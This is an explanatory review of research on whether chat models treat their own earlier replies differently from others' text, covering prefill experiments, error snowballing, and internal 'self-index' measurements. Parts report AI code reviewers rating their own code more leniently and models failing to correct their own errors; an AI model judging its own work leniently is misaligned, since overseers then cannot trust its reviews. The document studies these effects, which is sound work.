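# How language models treat their own earlier outputs and those of others

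## What the experiments vary and the two explanations they test

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text it uses to predict the next. This text is called the model's context, and it includes the user's messages, any documents the user pasted in, and the model's own earlier replies.

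Chat models often stick to what they wrote earlier in a conversation, including mistakes. One explanation is that a model favours this text because something marks it as the model's own. Another is that a model continues in line with whatever text it has read, so its own replies influence it no more than anyone else's words would in the same place. To test these explanations, experimenters keep a piece of text the same, change the signs of who wrote it, and measure whether the model corrects, keeps, rates or recognises it differently.

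The answer matters in practice because developers now let coding agents review code they have just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement. If authorship makes a review lenient, a developer can remove the leniency by showing the same code in a new conversation, inside a user's message. If any text in the context has the same effect, moving the code will do little to reduce the leniency.

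### One stream of tokens

Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces a base model. It can continue a news article or an argument between two characters in a play, and it has no special tie to any of the speakers. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its replies. G. and Lindsey point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) that post-training typically trains only the assistant's side of the dialogue, which is a good reason to suspect that a chat model might treat the assistant's words differently from everyone else's.

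A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains how the sequence is made. The software joins the messages and tags each with a role: "system" for standing instructions (usually at the start), "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's. The tags are themselves tokens. The software usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens an assistant turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

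Nothing else links one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for programmers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default: the program sends the whole history with every request. It also notes that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and its own example includes one that the programmer made up. The model does compute internal states as it reads, but the same tokens in the same order give the same states. So if a forged reply matches, token for token, what the model would have written at that point, nothing in the model can tell the forgery from the real thing. True authorship can affect behaviour only through features of the text and its fit with what surrounds it. (Reasoning that a model wrote before its reply, and that the software then dropped from the history, leaves no direct trace either.)

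Experimenters can write text into an assistant turn and observe what the model does next. Anthropic uses "prefill" strictly, for text that the programmer puts in a final assistant message for the model to continue. Its documentation gives the example of a multiple-choice question followed by the prefill "The answer is (", which leaves the model to supply the letter. Khullar and colleagues use the word more widely, for any text they insert as assistant content, including an earlier reply that a new user message then asks about. The wider sense is more useful for comparing experiments, but the position of the inserted text determines which models researchers can test. Among Claude models, only those of the 4.5 generation and earlier accept a prefill in the last position. Later models return an error, though they still accept invented replies earlier in the conversation.

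### The same error on either side of a boundary

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a very small example. The user's turn contains only the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" After the marker that opens the assistant's turn, Tsui supplied the sentence "The answer is 3." The model could then continue the turn, but in this example it ended the turn without correcting the error.

In the other version, the user's turn contains both the question and the sentence "The answer is 3," and the model replies in a new assistant turn. This time it objected that the answer is 2. Both versions give the model the same words in the same order, but here the boundary between the turns comes just after the false sentence instead of just before it. Tsui runs this comparison over many problems and models, and uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for the share of errors that a model corrects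 in the user's turn but not in its own.

### Three cues to authorship

Tsui's example changes one cue, role placement (the turn where a text appears). A second cue is the stated label, a sentence such as "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this". The third is true origin, or who actually produced the text, regardless of its turn or label. In ordinary use all three match, but experimenters can make them differ by using prefills or copying text.

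| Who produced the text | Text in an assistant turn | Text in a user turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test | An ordinary reply, left in place | The experimenter copies the reply into a user's message, usually in a new conversation |
| A person or another model | A prefill | An ordinary user message that contains the text |

A label can go with any of the four combinations, and it can be false.

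Khullar and colleagues vary role placement and true origin independently and test labels separately. Other experiments isolate a single cue. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, place the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message. Their texts are neutral descriptions of about fifty to sixty-five tokens, with no "I" or "you" and no instruction, and the tested model need not have written them. They argue that the assigned role is the right thing to study because a deployed model's context "is its record of what it wrote". St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, use user and assistant placement to test whether models can identify their own texts. They show the candidates either together in one user message or as separate assistant replies to the same request.

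Researchers call text on-policy when the model generated it in the situation where it appears, and off-policy when it came from elsewhere, including from the same model in a different situation. For example, G. and Lindsey took the opening words of a model's answer to "Describe haggis" and placed them after a different request, "Think of a food". The words were then off-policy, because the model might have written about pizza if left alone. Similarly, when an experimenter copies a model's reply into a user's message, the model is still the source of the text, but the setting has changed.

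### What each explanation predicts

Self-directed consistency is a tendency to keep to or favour earlier text because it is marked as the model's own or because the model recognises it. General coherence pressure is a tendency to continue in line with any text in the context, whoever wrote it. Much of the vocabulary for self-directed consistency comes from psychology. People invest more in a failing course of action because they began it (commitment bias), and they remember their past choices as better than the options they turned down (choice-supportive bias). In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) applied the term "choice-supportive bias" to models that changed their answers less often when those answers were visible to them.

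The cleanest comparison changes only role placement, moving the same text from a user turn to an assistant turn. Self-directed consistency predicts that the model will then correct the text less, keep to it more and rate it higher. General coherence pressure predicts no difference, because the context contains the same words either way.

Labeling a text "you wrote this" is a weaker test than placing it in the assistant turn. If self-directed consistency responds to stated authorship, the label should have a similar effect to the placement. But a model might pick up authorship from the structure of the transcript and be unaffected by the label, so a label with no effect would count only against the version of self-directed consistency that responds to stated authorship. General coherence pressure predicts that the label will have no effect beyond that of adding a few words to the text.

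True origin is hard to vary alone, because a different author normally means a different text. Experiments can instead keep the text fixed and change which model reads it. Khullar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rate the same code, which GPT-5 had written. Some models rate more harshly than others, so the useful comparison is how much each model's rating rises when the code moves from a user turn to an assistant turn. General coherence pressure predicts a similar rise for both models. If recognition plays a part, GPT-5's rating should rise more.

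One of Khullar and colleagues' designs uses multiple-choice questions to test the rival explanation more directly. The model rates every option, picks one, and rates them all again. An option's rating might rise just because it appears in the assistant's turn, which would be anchoring. They therefore compare the model's real choice with the options it did not choose, and count the effect as self-favouring only if the real choice gains more.

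*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) makes the same distinction in different terms. In its experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote an essay and then shifted its stated attitudes. The simpler explanation, which the paper calls "context window effects", is that the essay's tone carries over into later answers. The shift was much larger when the researchers gave GPT-4o the appearance of a free choice about which essay to write. They had not expected carry-over alone to produce this increase, and they conclude that the results partly reflect something like the human need for consistency. That conclusion is open to challenge because the wording that offers the choice is also part of the context, and the model was trained on human writing, which includes many accounts of people standing by their choices.

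Role placement cannot exclude an intermediate possibility. Speakers in books and transcripts mostly agree with themselves, so a pure text predictor could learn to keep every speaker consistent. It would then treat an error differently when it appears in the assistant's turn, without favouring the assistant over any other character. Li and colleagues partly address this by also comparing user and system messages, which shows how much difference any change of role makes. G. and Lindsey run the same texts through a base model. An effect that appears only after post-training is harder to attribute to habits learned from text in general.

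### What else changes along with the author

Moving a text between turns tends to change other things too, including its position. Models can use a text's position as a proxy for its role. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found this in models fine-tuned to tell system instructions from user text. The models gave special status only to the tokens nearest the beginning, and they largely stopped distinguishing the two roles when a harmless general sentence came before the key instruction. To control for position, Li and colleagues test their message both as the opening of the conversation and as the answer to a request. They separately check that matching the token positions leaves their classifications unchanged. When St. Amand and colleagues show a model two candidate texts side by side, they present each pair twice, with the order swapped.

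The "1 + 1" example also varies whether the model is continuing a message or starting a new one. The model continues a message already under way when the error is in the assistant's turn, but starts a new one when the error is in the user's turn, and a reply is an obvious place to disagree with a claim. Hugging Face has separate settings for the two cases, one that adds a marker for a new turn and one that removes the marker that ends the old one. Tsui concedes that role and turn position "cannot be varied independently" in this design, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. Experiments avoid the problem if both versions end with the same question from the user, since the model then starts a new turn in each. Kumaran and colleagues do this when they ask for a final answer, and Khullar and colleagues do it when they place code in an earlier assistant turn and then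 ask for a rating.

When the texts differ, their quality is a confound. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim the better text as their own. Models identified their own writing almost perfectly when the other text came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. A model that attributes good writing to itself would produce this pattern even if it couldn't recognise its own work. The researchers tried to remove the effect by comparing only models of nearly equal strength, but this left too few samples to settle the question.

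A model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may not know the right answer. Tsui therefore injects errors into the model's output and checks that the model can fix the same errors when a user makes them. But G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not its natural behaviour, because the prefilled text can conflict with what the model was about to write. If a model stays consistent with its earlier replies partly because it recognises them as its own, experiments with forged replies will understate that consistency.

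The hardest confound to remove is familiar style, and describing it takes two measures. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p* summed over all the candidates, measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if two tokens split it evenly, so low entropy means high confidence. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts an existing text. Each token has a surprise of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. A perplexity of 2 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss.

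A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, because the model chose those tokens for being likely. If a model rates predictable text highly, whoever wrote it, it will also rate its own text highly, and this will look like self-favouring. G. and Lindsey had five models each read answers that all five had written to the same twenty prompts, which shows whether one model's text is simply easy for every model to predict. This crossed design cannot fully separate recognition from familiarity, because a model's own style is the one it finds most familiar. Moving identical text between turns removes differences in style, because the reader and the words stay the same.

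## How any earlier text pulls later text towards it

A model could stick to its earlier replies without having any notion of self. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of real documents. These documents keep to a subject, reuse names and contain few contradictions, so a model predicts them better if it relies on the earlier text. If a character in a story has been called Ms Halloran, that name will probably appear again, and a model can learn this without knowing who wrote the story.

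### How repetition feeds on itself

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, measured this regularity in more than 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The more often a word had already appeared in the preceding text, the more likely it was to come next. When they wrote the sentence "Answer is A" several times in a row and started it once more, the probability that LLaMA-7B, a base model, gave to "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions also greatly raised the probability of ordinary sentences, and even of strings of random words, in every model they tested.

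Repeating only part of a sentence is enough to produce the pull. In another test, the researchers kept two tokens of a sentence and replaced all the others with random ones at each repetition. After several repetitions, the probability of the later token rose from near 0 to about 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them. The effect was stronger in larger models. The researchers assembled all these texts, which had no speakers, so the pull cannot depend on signs of who wrote the text.

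Part of the mechanism is known. Some attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier tokens, specialise in copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest kind, the induction head. If the current token appeared earlier, the head finds the token that followed it and makes that token more likely now. For example, if "Ms Halloran" appeared earlier, the head would make "Halloran" more likely after another "Ms". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies a second kind that copies meaning instead of exact tokens, which matters for translation and loose paraphrase. An earlier claim can therefore return in different words. Induction heads are unlikely to explain every case, because *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that models use their attention heads differently when repetition follows natural text than when examples in the prompt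 induce it.

Researchers disagree about whether the training text or these copying circuits cause repetition, as *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) explains. The two accounts are compatible. The paper cites Aoyama and Wilcox's finding that induction heads form only if word pairs repeat often enough in the training data.

This general pull can look like a model's preference for its own words. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) sorted Wikipedia sentences by the probability a model initially gave them, and found that repetition raised the probability of the likelier sentences more. A model's own sentences usually start out likely, so they should attract repetition more strongly than sentences from other sources, even if the model cannot tell the two apart.

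### Errors that lead to more errors

The same pull applies to false statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The models had apparently made these claims because they fitted an answer already given, even though the models could recognise most of them as false. The researchers called this hallucination snowballing.

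Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers by comparing how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one. The ratio was 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model he tested and rose to 1.71 in larger ones. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims after a supported one (the rate fell from 74% to 29%), but an unsupported claim increased their risk of making another by more. A hard topic could produce runs of errors even if one error didn't lead to the next, so Chakrabarti also ran the comparison on only those answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

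He then intervened after the errors, using a stronger model to score the candidate tokens. Where the two models disagreed sharply, he lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusual. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, which is evidence that what happens after the first error helps cause later ones. But the intervention also brings in the stronger model's knowledge, so it may prevent errors unrelated to the first.

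Neither study tests the same false claim when someone else makes it, so neither can separate a model's consistency with itself from a general pressure towards coherence. *MM-Snowball* (2026) comes closer, using image dialogues in which a scripted questioner assumes something the picture does not contain and later questions refer back to it as "it" or "they". Models tended to follow the corrupted conversation instead of the image. The false premise came from the questioner, but once a model has accepted it, the model's own reply repeats it too. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers one explanation for both situations: false premises and repeated wrong answers each strengthen an association between the earlier words and a false continuation.

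### Long conversations and agent runs

Even if a model is equally reliable at every step, it is more likely to make an error somewhere in a longer task. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is 0.99 to the power *t*, which falls to a half after about 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked whether past errors also make each new step less reliable. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

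The researchers then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The largest models they tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect after an error-free history but less accurate after one with errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every previous answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

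Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning, but their experiment can't establish that it is specific to a model's own turns. The model need not have written the errors, since the experimenters made them up, but all of them were inserted in assistant turns. The effect might be just as large if a user had supplied the wrong totals. The researchers compare it to in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They also read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. That estimate is weaker evidence, because an agent can also repeat a failed action when it can't generate a better one.

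In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a series of records and began each answer with a count of the records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers, and in all 20 runs the model carried on from the false number. In another 20 runs, each later user message began with a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote each number, because the reminder was also more recent, came with every message and described its number as valid. Adding one to the last number is also an obvious way to do the task, whoever wrote that number.

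Reasoning before answering does not completely remove the pull of earlier text. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) documents models that get stuck in loops while reasoning, using a statement as a premise to reach the same statement again. Loops of whole statements were much more common in reasoning models than in base or ordinary chat models. Reasoning may reduce the influence of a model's old answers while also producing new text for it to repeat.

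### What happens when the old replies are gone

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed past replies from 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten rounds long. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answered the users' later messages with the full history and with each of four shortened versions. GPT-5 compared each answer from a shortened history with the full-history answer. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

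| What the model read besides the new message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of the text in old replies was therefore unnecessary. Removing every reply lowered quality only modestly, partly because many messages did not depend on the replies. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Others gave feedback specific enough for a model to start again from the user's messages alone.

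Old replies sometimes made new ones worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method, UMAP, and later asked for code that used another, t-SNE. With its old reply in the context, the model carried a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug. Without the old reply, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call such cases context pollution, and their automated annotator found it in 14.3% of 729 answers by GPT-5.2. Most often, the model kept to the content or style of an old reply although the user had asked for something different. On 103 maths problems that the user revealed piece by piece, removing the old replies recovered some of the accuracy that models lose in this format.

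To check whether length alone caused these problems, the researchers took the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories and replaced the old replies with equally long Wikipedia passages or unrelated code. None of the new answers showed the problem. The content of the old replies evidently matters, but this is little evidence about the effect of authorship, because replacing the replies also removed the error that the model had carried over. Testing authorship would require moving the same replies into a user's message.

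GPT-5.2 once apologised for the filler, calling it "my earlier replies", and Huang and colleagues suggest that models may treat assistant turns as privileged. One remark is weak evidence for this, because a model that merely continues a transcript in the assistant's voice would also use "my".

Despite the paper's title, most of the replies in the main experiment were not the tested models' own, because the researchers kept the recorded replies from GPT-4 and other commercial models. In a further experiment, they fed each model its own replies instead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had done better with the recorded replies than with no replies, but they did worse with their own replies than with none. This comparison does vary who actually wrote the replies, but the recorded replies may also have been better, which would explain the difference even if authorship had no effect.

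### When the earlier text belongs to another speaker

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with wrong answers placed either in past assistant turns or in the user's message. Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems dropped by an average of 37% when the error was the assistant's and 39% when it was the user's. On coding problems, it dropped by 36% and 45%. The assistant's earlier text had the larger effect on controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. Models switched to the opposite stance in 28% of responses if the assistant had apparently taken it before, and in 18% if the user supported it.

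Wrong text thus pulls models towards it whether it comes from the user or the assistant, as general coherence pressure predicts. The differences between the two are harder to interpret, because the wording and the number of repetitions changed along with the speaker. In the coding test, the user suggested a solution once, while the assistant gave it in five separate turns. Repetition can have a large effect. In 50 attempts at an open-ended question, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave about 49 different answers. It gave 34 after two assistant turns containing the same sample answer, and 8 after five. A single suggestion from the user reduced the number to 28, so one mention by the user had more effect than two by the assistant.

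Language models also adapt to another speaker's style. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took dialogues from everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews, and had a model replace one of the two speakers from the sixth turn onwards. They tested 16 models, half base and half instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). The models usually matched the other speaker's last turn better than a random line did, and often better than the original human reply. In 79% of model-dataset combinations, the model's vocabulary was significantly closer to the other speaker's than the human's was. Instruction-tuned models generally adapted less than base models, so this tendency does not originate in instruction tuning.

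Blevins and colleagues also compared the model's first line with each of the five turns before it. People resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's. On most measures, the models likewise resembled the speaker they had replaced more than the other speaker. A human had written the replaced speaker's turns, so the models were keeping a character consistent rather than recognising their own writing. Names were an exception, since models drew them heavily from the latest turn, which was the other speaker's.

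The models may have learned this from how people talk, and human habits are mixed. Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution and Alignment*, studied telephone calls and conversations in which one person guides another along a route on a map. Speakers reused their own single words more than their partner's, but repeated multi-word phrases more when they shared them with their partner. Older models such as GPT-2 reproduced these patterns only partly and inconsistently. A model that imitated human dialogue well would therefore treat the two sides of a conversation differently, and which side had more influence would depend on what the experimenter measured.

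## How the role tag changes a model's internal handling of the same text

The dialogue studies compared speakers who had used different words, so they could not isolate the effect of the role. Li and colleagues gave the same text different roles and examined what happened inside the model. In each of its layers, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as coordinates to measure how far apart two versions of a text are. If moving a text into the assistant's turn shifts its position, the role has changed how the model handles the text, even when the reply stays the same.

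### One text in three roles

Li and colleagues used 150 neutral texts, such as a description of the entries on a ledger page, and presented each one in the assistant, user and system roles. In the main version of the test, the text came first in the conversation, followed by a user message with a question or a neutral request. They fitted their measurements on 75 of the texts and evaluated them on the other 75, which shared no wording with the first set. They tested 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. Outsiders can inspect the internal states of such models because the developers publish the parameters.

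They describe the state of a token in the text, at a given layer, as a sum:

*h*(*r*) ≈ *c* + **1**[*r* = A] *u* + *ε*(*r*)

Here *h*(*r*) is the state when the text has the role *r*, which can be A (assistant), U (user) or S (system). The term *c* comes from the content and is the same in every role. The bracket equals 1 for an assistant message and 0 for the others, so the offset *u* appears only in assistant messages. This offset is the self-index, which marks text in the model's own turn. The term *ε*(*r*) contains everything else.

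Li and colleagues distinguish the self-index from self-reference, the ability to recognise one's own earlier messages. A model needs the offset to recognise its own messages, but it may have the offset and not use it for this. The distinction comes from biology. A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, yet most species fail the mirror test. The researchers leave aside whether models have any subjective experience.

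### Measuring the difference

If the offset is large, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together, and the assistant version should lie apart from both. Li and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

*R*(A) = *D*(US) / ½[*D*(AU) + *D*(AS)]

*D*(US) is the distance between the user and system versions, and the other two terms are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. Suppose the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from both. *R*(A) is then 0.25, and the same ratio for the user version is 1.6. A layer carries the self-index if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one such layer lies beyond the first third of its depth. The researchers measured the distances both on the text itself and at the point where the model begins its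 answer.

Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B met it at all 64 layers, and the assistant version was distinct from the others for all 75 test texts.

The role also changed the models' next-token predictions. The researchers compared these predictions across the three versions at each token of the text, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They divided the divergence between the assistant version and the others by the divergence between the user and system versions. A ratio of 1 means that moving a text into the assistant's turn changes the predictions as much as moving it from a user message to a system message.

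The effect of an early cue tends to fade as a model reads on, so Li and colleagues also compared the size of the difference between roles in the first and last thirds of the text. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant text and other text was 99% as large in the last third as in the first, while the difference between user and system text was 50% as large.

| Group of models | Number of models | Median divergence ratio | Share of the difference kept, compared with user against system |
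|---|---|---|---|
| No self-index, no recognition | 12 | 0.46 | 4 points less |
| Self-index, no recognition | 6 | 1.3 | 9 points more |
| Self-index and recognition | 7 | 5.1 | 14 points more |

Any change early in a conversation could affect how a model reads the rest, so the researchers also measured the effect of changing an ordinary word. They kept the text in a user message and changed one word in the sentence before it, for example from "hospital" to "school". In models that recognised their own messages, the median effect on predictions was 8% of the effect of moving the text from a user message to an assistant message. In models with neither a self-index nor recognition, it was 81%, so the assistant's role tag had only slightly more influence than an ordinary word.

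The measurements all describe the same difference between states, so they are not independent evidence. For a small difference *δ* in the last layer, the divergence is about ½*δ*ᵀ*Fδ*, where the matrix *F* measures how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. If the predictions are as sensitive to the offset as to other directions, the divergence ratio should be about 1/*R*(A)². The divergence ratio and 1/*R*(A) ranked the 25 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.94). The ratio grew roughly as 1/*R*(A) to the power 1.57, and the 95% interval of 1.25 to 2.13 includes the predicted 2. This agreement shows that the offset affects the model's predictions.

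### Recognising a message as one's own

To test recognition, the researchers asked each model who had written the message before the question. The options were "you (the AI assistant)", "the user" and "the system", in varying order. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages.

Qwen3.8-27B, answering without written reasoning, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven models that passed had a self-index. If the index and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the 13 models with an index would be 0.004.

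However, an index was not enough for a model to recognize assistant messages as its own. GLM-4.6V-Flash had one at every layer, yet without reasoning it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for assistant messages and 0.54 for others. Written reasoning helped some models use the index. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could not tell the messages apart without reasoning, but with reasoning it answered "you" for 66% of assistant messages and none of the others. Models without an index answered "you" for at most 8% of assistant messages, even after reasoning.

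The models that met the pass mark performed very differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of assistant messages and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B for 17%, but both count as recognising their own messages because each gave that answer less often for other messages.

A model's classification can also depend on where the message appears. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on a version in which the message answered a user's request. Five models recognised their own messages, and again, every model that did so had a self-index. One of the five, Google's Gemma-4-31B, had shown neither recognition nor a self-index when the message opened the conversation.

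More capable models were not more likely to have either level. The levels were unrelated to published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and only moderately related to total model size.

### Editing the index

The index and recognition might occur together because of some third property, so Li and colleagues changed the index directly. They worked with six models that had passed the recognition test, one of them both with and without reasoning, and proceeded as follows:

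1. At each layer, they compared the states of the 75 fitting texts in the assistant and user roles, and found the eight directions along which the states differed most. A state's values along these directions are its index coordinates.
2. To remove the index, they ran the model on an assistant message but replaced its index coordinates with those of the same text in a user message.
3. To install the index, they did the reverse, giving a user message the coordinates of the assistant version.
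4. As a control, they made the same replacements along eight random directions.

The replacement rule is *x* ← *x* + (*yB* − *xB*)*B*ᵀ, where *x* is the state being edited, *y* is the state from the other role, and the columns of *B* are the eight directions. The rule replaces the values of *x* along those directions with those of *y* and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged. The edits covered the message and the question after it, but not the role tag before the message.

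The table gives the effect of each edit as a share of the original gap between assistant and user messages. A share above 100% means the edit pushed the answers past those for an ordinary message in the other role.

| Model | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for user messages | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
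| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removing the eight directions worked in every case, leaving at most 7% "you" answers. Installing them was less reliable and had almost no effect in GLM-5.3-Flash. Eight directions can evidently be necessary for recognition without being sufficient to produce it. Installing 64 directions instead of eight increased the effect in every case, but still closed only 21% of the gap in GLM-5.3-Flash.

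The random edits had almost no effect on the Qwen and gpt-oss models, but the control is less convincing for the weaker recognisers. In one random draw, replacing eight random directions closed 36% of the gap in MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and 21% in EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, where the gap was smaller.

In the Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss models, swapping the coordinates of user and system messages raised the rate of "you" answers by at most 10 points, so the answer depended specifically on the assistant's coordinates. In these models, the edits had most of their effect at the template tokens that mark the end of the message and in the first two thirds of the layers.

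An edit might also change the answer by damaging the model's ability to read the message or to compute. To check, the researchers asked for the last number in the message and for the product of two unrelated two-digit numbers. Every edited model answered at least 93% of these questions correctly, for every role and every edit. On the message itself, however, removal eliminated 74% to 94% of the difference in next-token predictions between the assistant and user versions, while random edits eliminated at most 8%.

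### A game that never asks who wrote the message

Recognition is an unusual task, and a model might use the index only when asked about authorship. Li and colleagues therefore designed a number-guessing game. The system message explains that a setter thinks of a secret number and a guesser tries to find it. The researchers then put the statement "I'm the setter for this game" in either an assistant or a user turn, and the user told the model to make its move. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the statement was in the assistant turn, since that makes it the setter, and guess a number if the statement was in the user turn.

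The researchers used two versions of the rules, and included a model only if it played correctly before any edit and could answer a simple question about the game. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B failed because they acted as the setter in nearly every trial game, even when the user had taken that role. A model can therefore answer a question about authorship somewhat better than chance without using authorship when it has to act on it.

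The other four models played with at least one version of the rules, which gave nine combinations of model, reasoning mode and rules. Removing the index made the model act as the setter less often in six of the nine, and installing it made this more frequent in seven. No edit had the opposite effect. In gpt-oss-120b, removing the index reduced the share of games in which the model acted as the setter from 100% to zero. In gpt-oss-20b, installing it raised that share by 56 percentage points under one version of the rules and by 72 under the other. Random edits changed it by at most 2 points.

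The failures show that a model can play the right role without the index. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B still played correctly in every game after the index was removed, although the same edit had eliminated its recognition. The edits left the role tags intact, so the model may have taken its role from them in some other way.

The game is evidence against the simplest form of general coherence pressure, in which only the words in the context matter, because the models acted differently on the same announcement depending on whose turn it was in. But following any conversation requires working out whom "I" refers to, and a model can do this without favouring its own text. Li and colleagues did not test whether the index affects error correction or ratings, although Tsui found that subtracting a direction for conversational role made a model correct errors in its own turn more often.

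### Formatting that comes with the role

The versions sometimes differ in more than the role word. Many chat templates add formatting to earlier assistant messages, such as an empty block where the model's reasoning would have been. Of the 13 models with a self-index in the main test, 11 had templates that did this, including all seven that recognised their own messages.

Formatting had a large effect on the results for Qwen3.8-27B. When Li and colleagues left out the empty block and turned reasoning off, the probability of "you" for assistant messages dropped from 0.79 to 0.10. The index remained at only nine of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the model, which would not meet the researchers' own standard. More of the effect survived with reasoning on. The index remained at 51 layers on the text, and the model answered "you" for 63% of assistant messages.

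This complicates a comparison between versions of Qwen. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues conjecture that the index forms during training that rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from outside information, such as reinforcement learning on agent tasks. However, the templates of the two older versions add no formatting to assistant messages, so the template may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the older models almost never answered "you" even with reasoning, while Qwen3.8-27B often did without the extra formatting.

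Li and colleagues argue that the index is more than a surface feature of the template, because installing it in a user message, which has none of the formatting, produces "you" answers. This shows that the model stores the index in its states, but not where the index came from, since the installed coordinates were taken from a conversation that contained the formatting. Other evidence supports their claim more strongly. Two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, had an index without any added formatting, though neither recognised its own messages. Gemma-4-31B, whose template also adds none, recognised its own messages when they answered a request. When the researchers prevented later tokens in the gpt-oss models from attending to the added formatting tokens, the rate of "you" answers fell only from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and from 97% to 94% in the larger.

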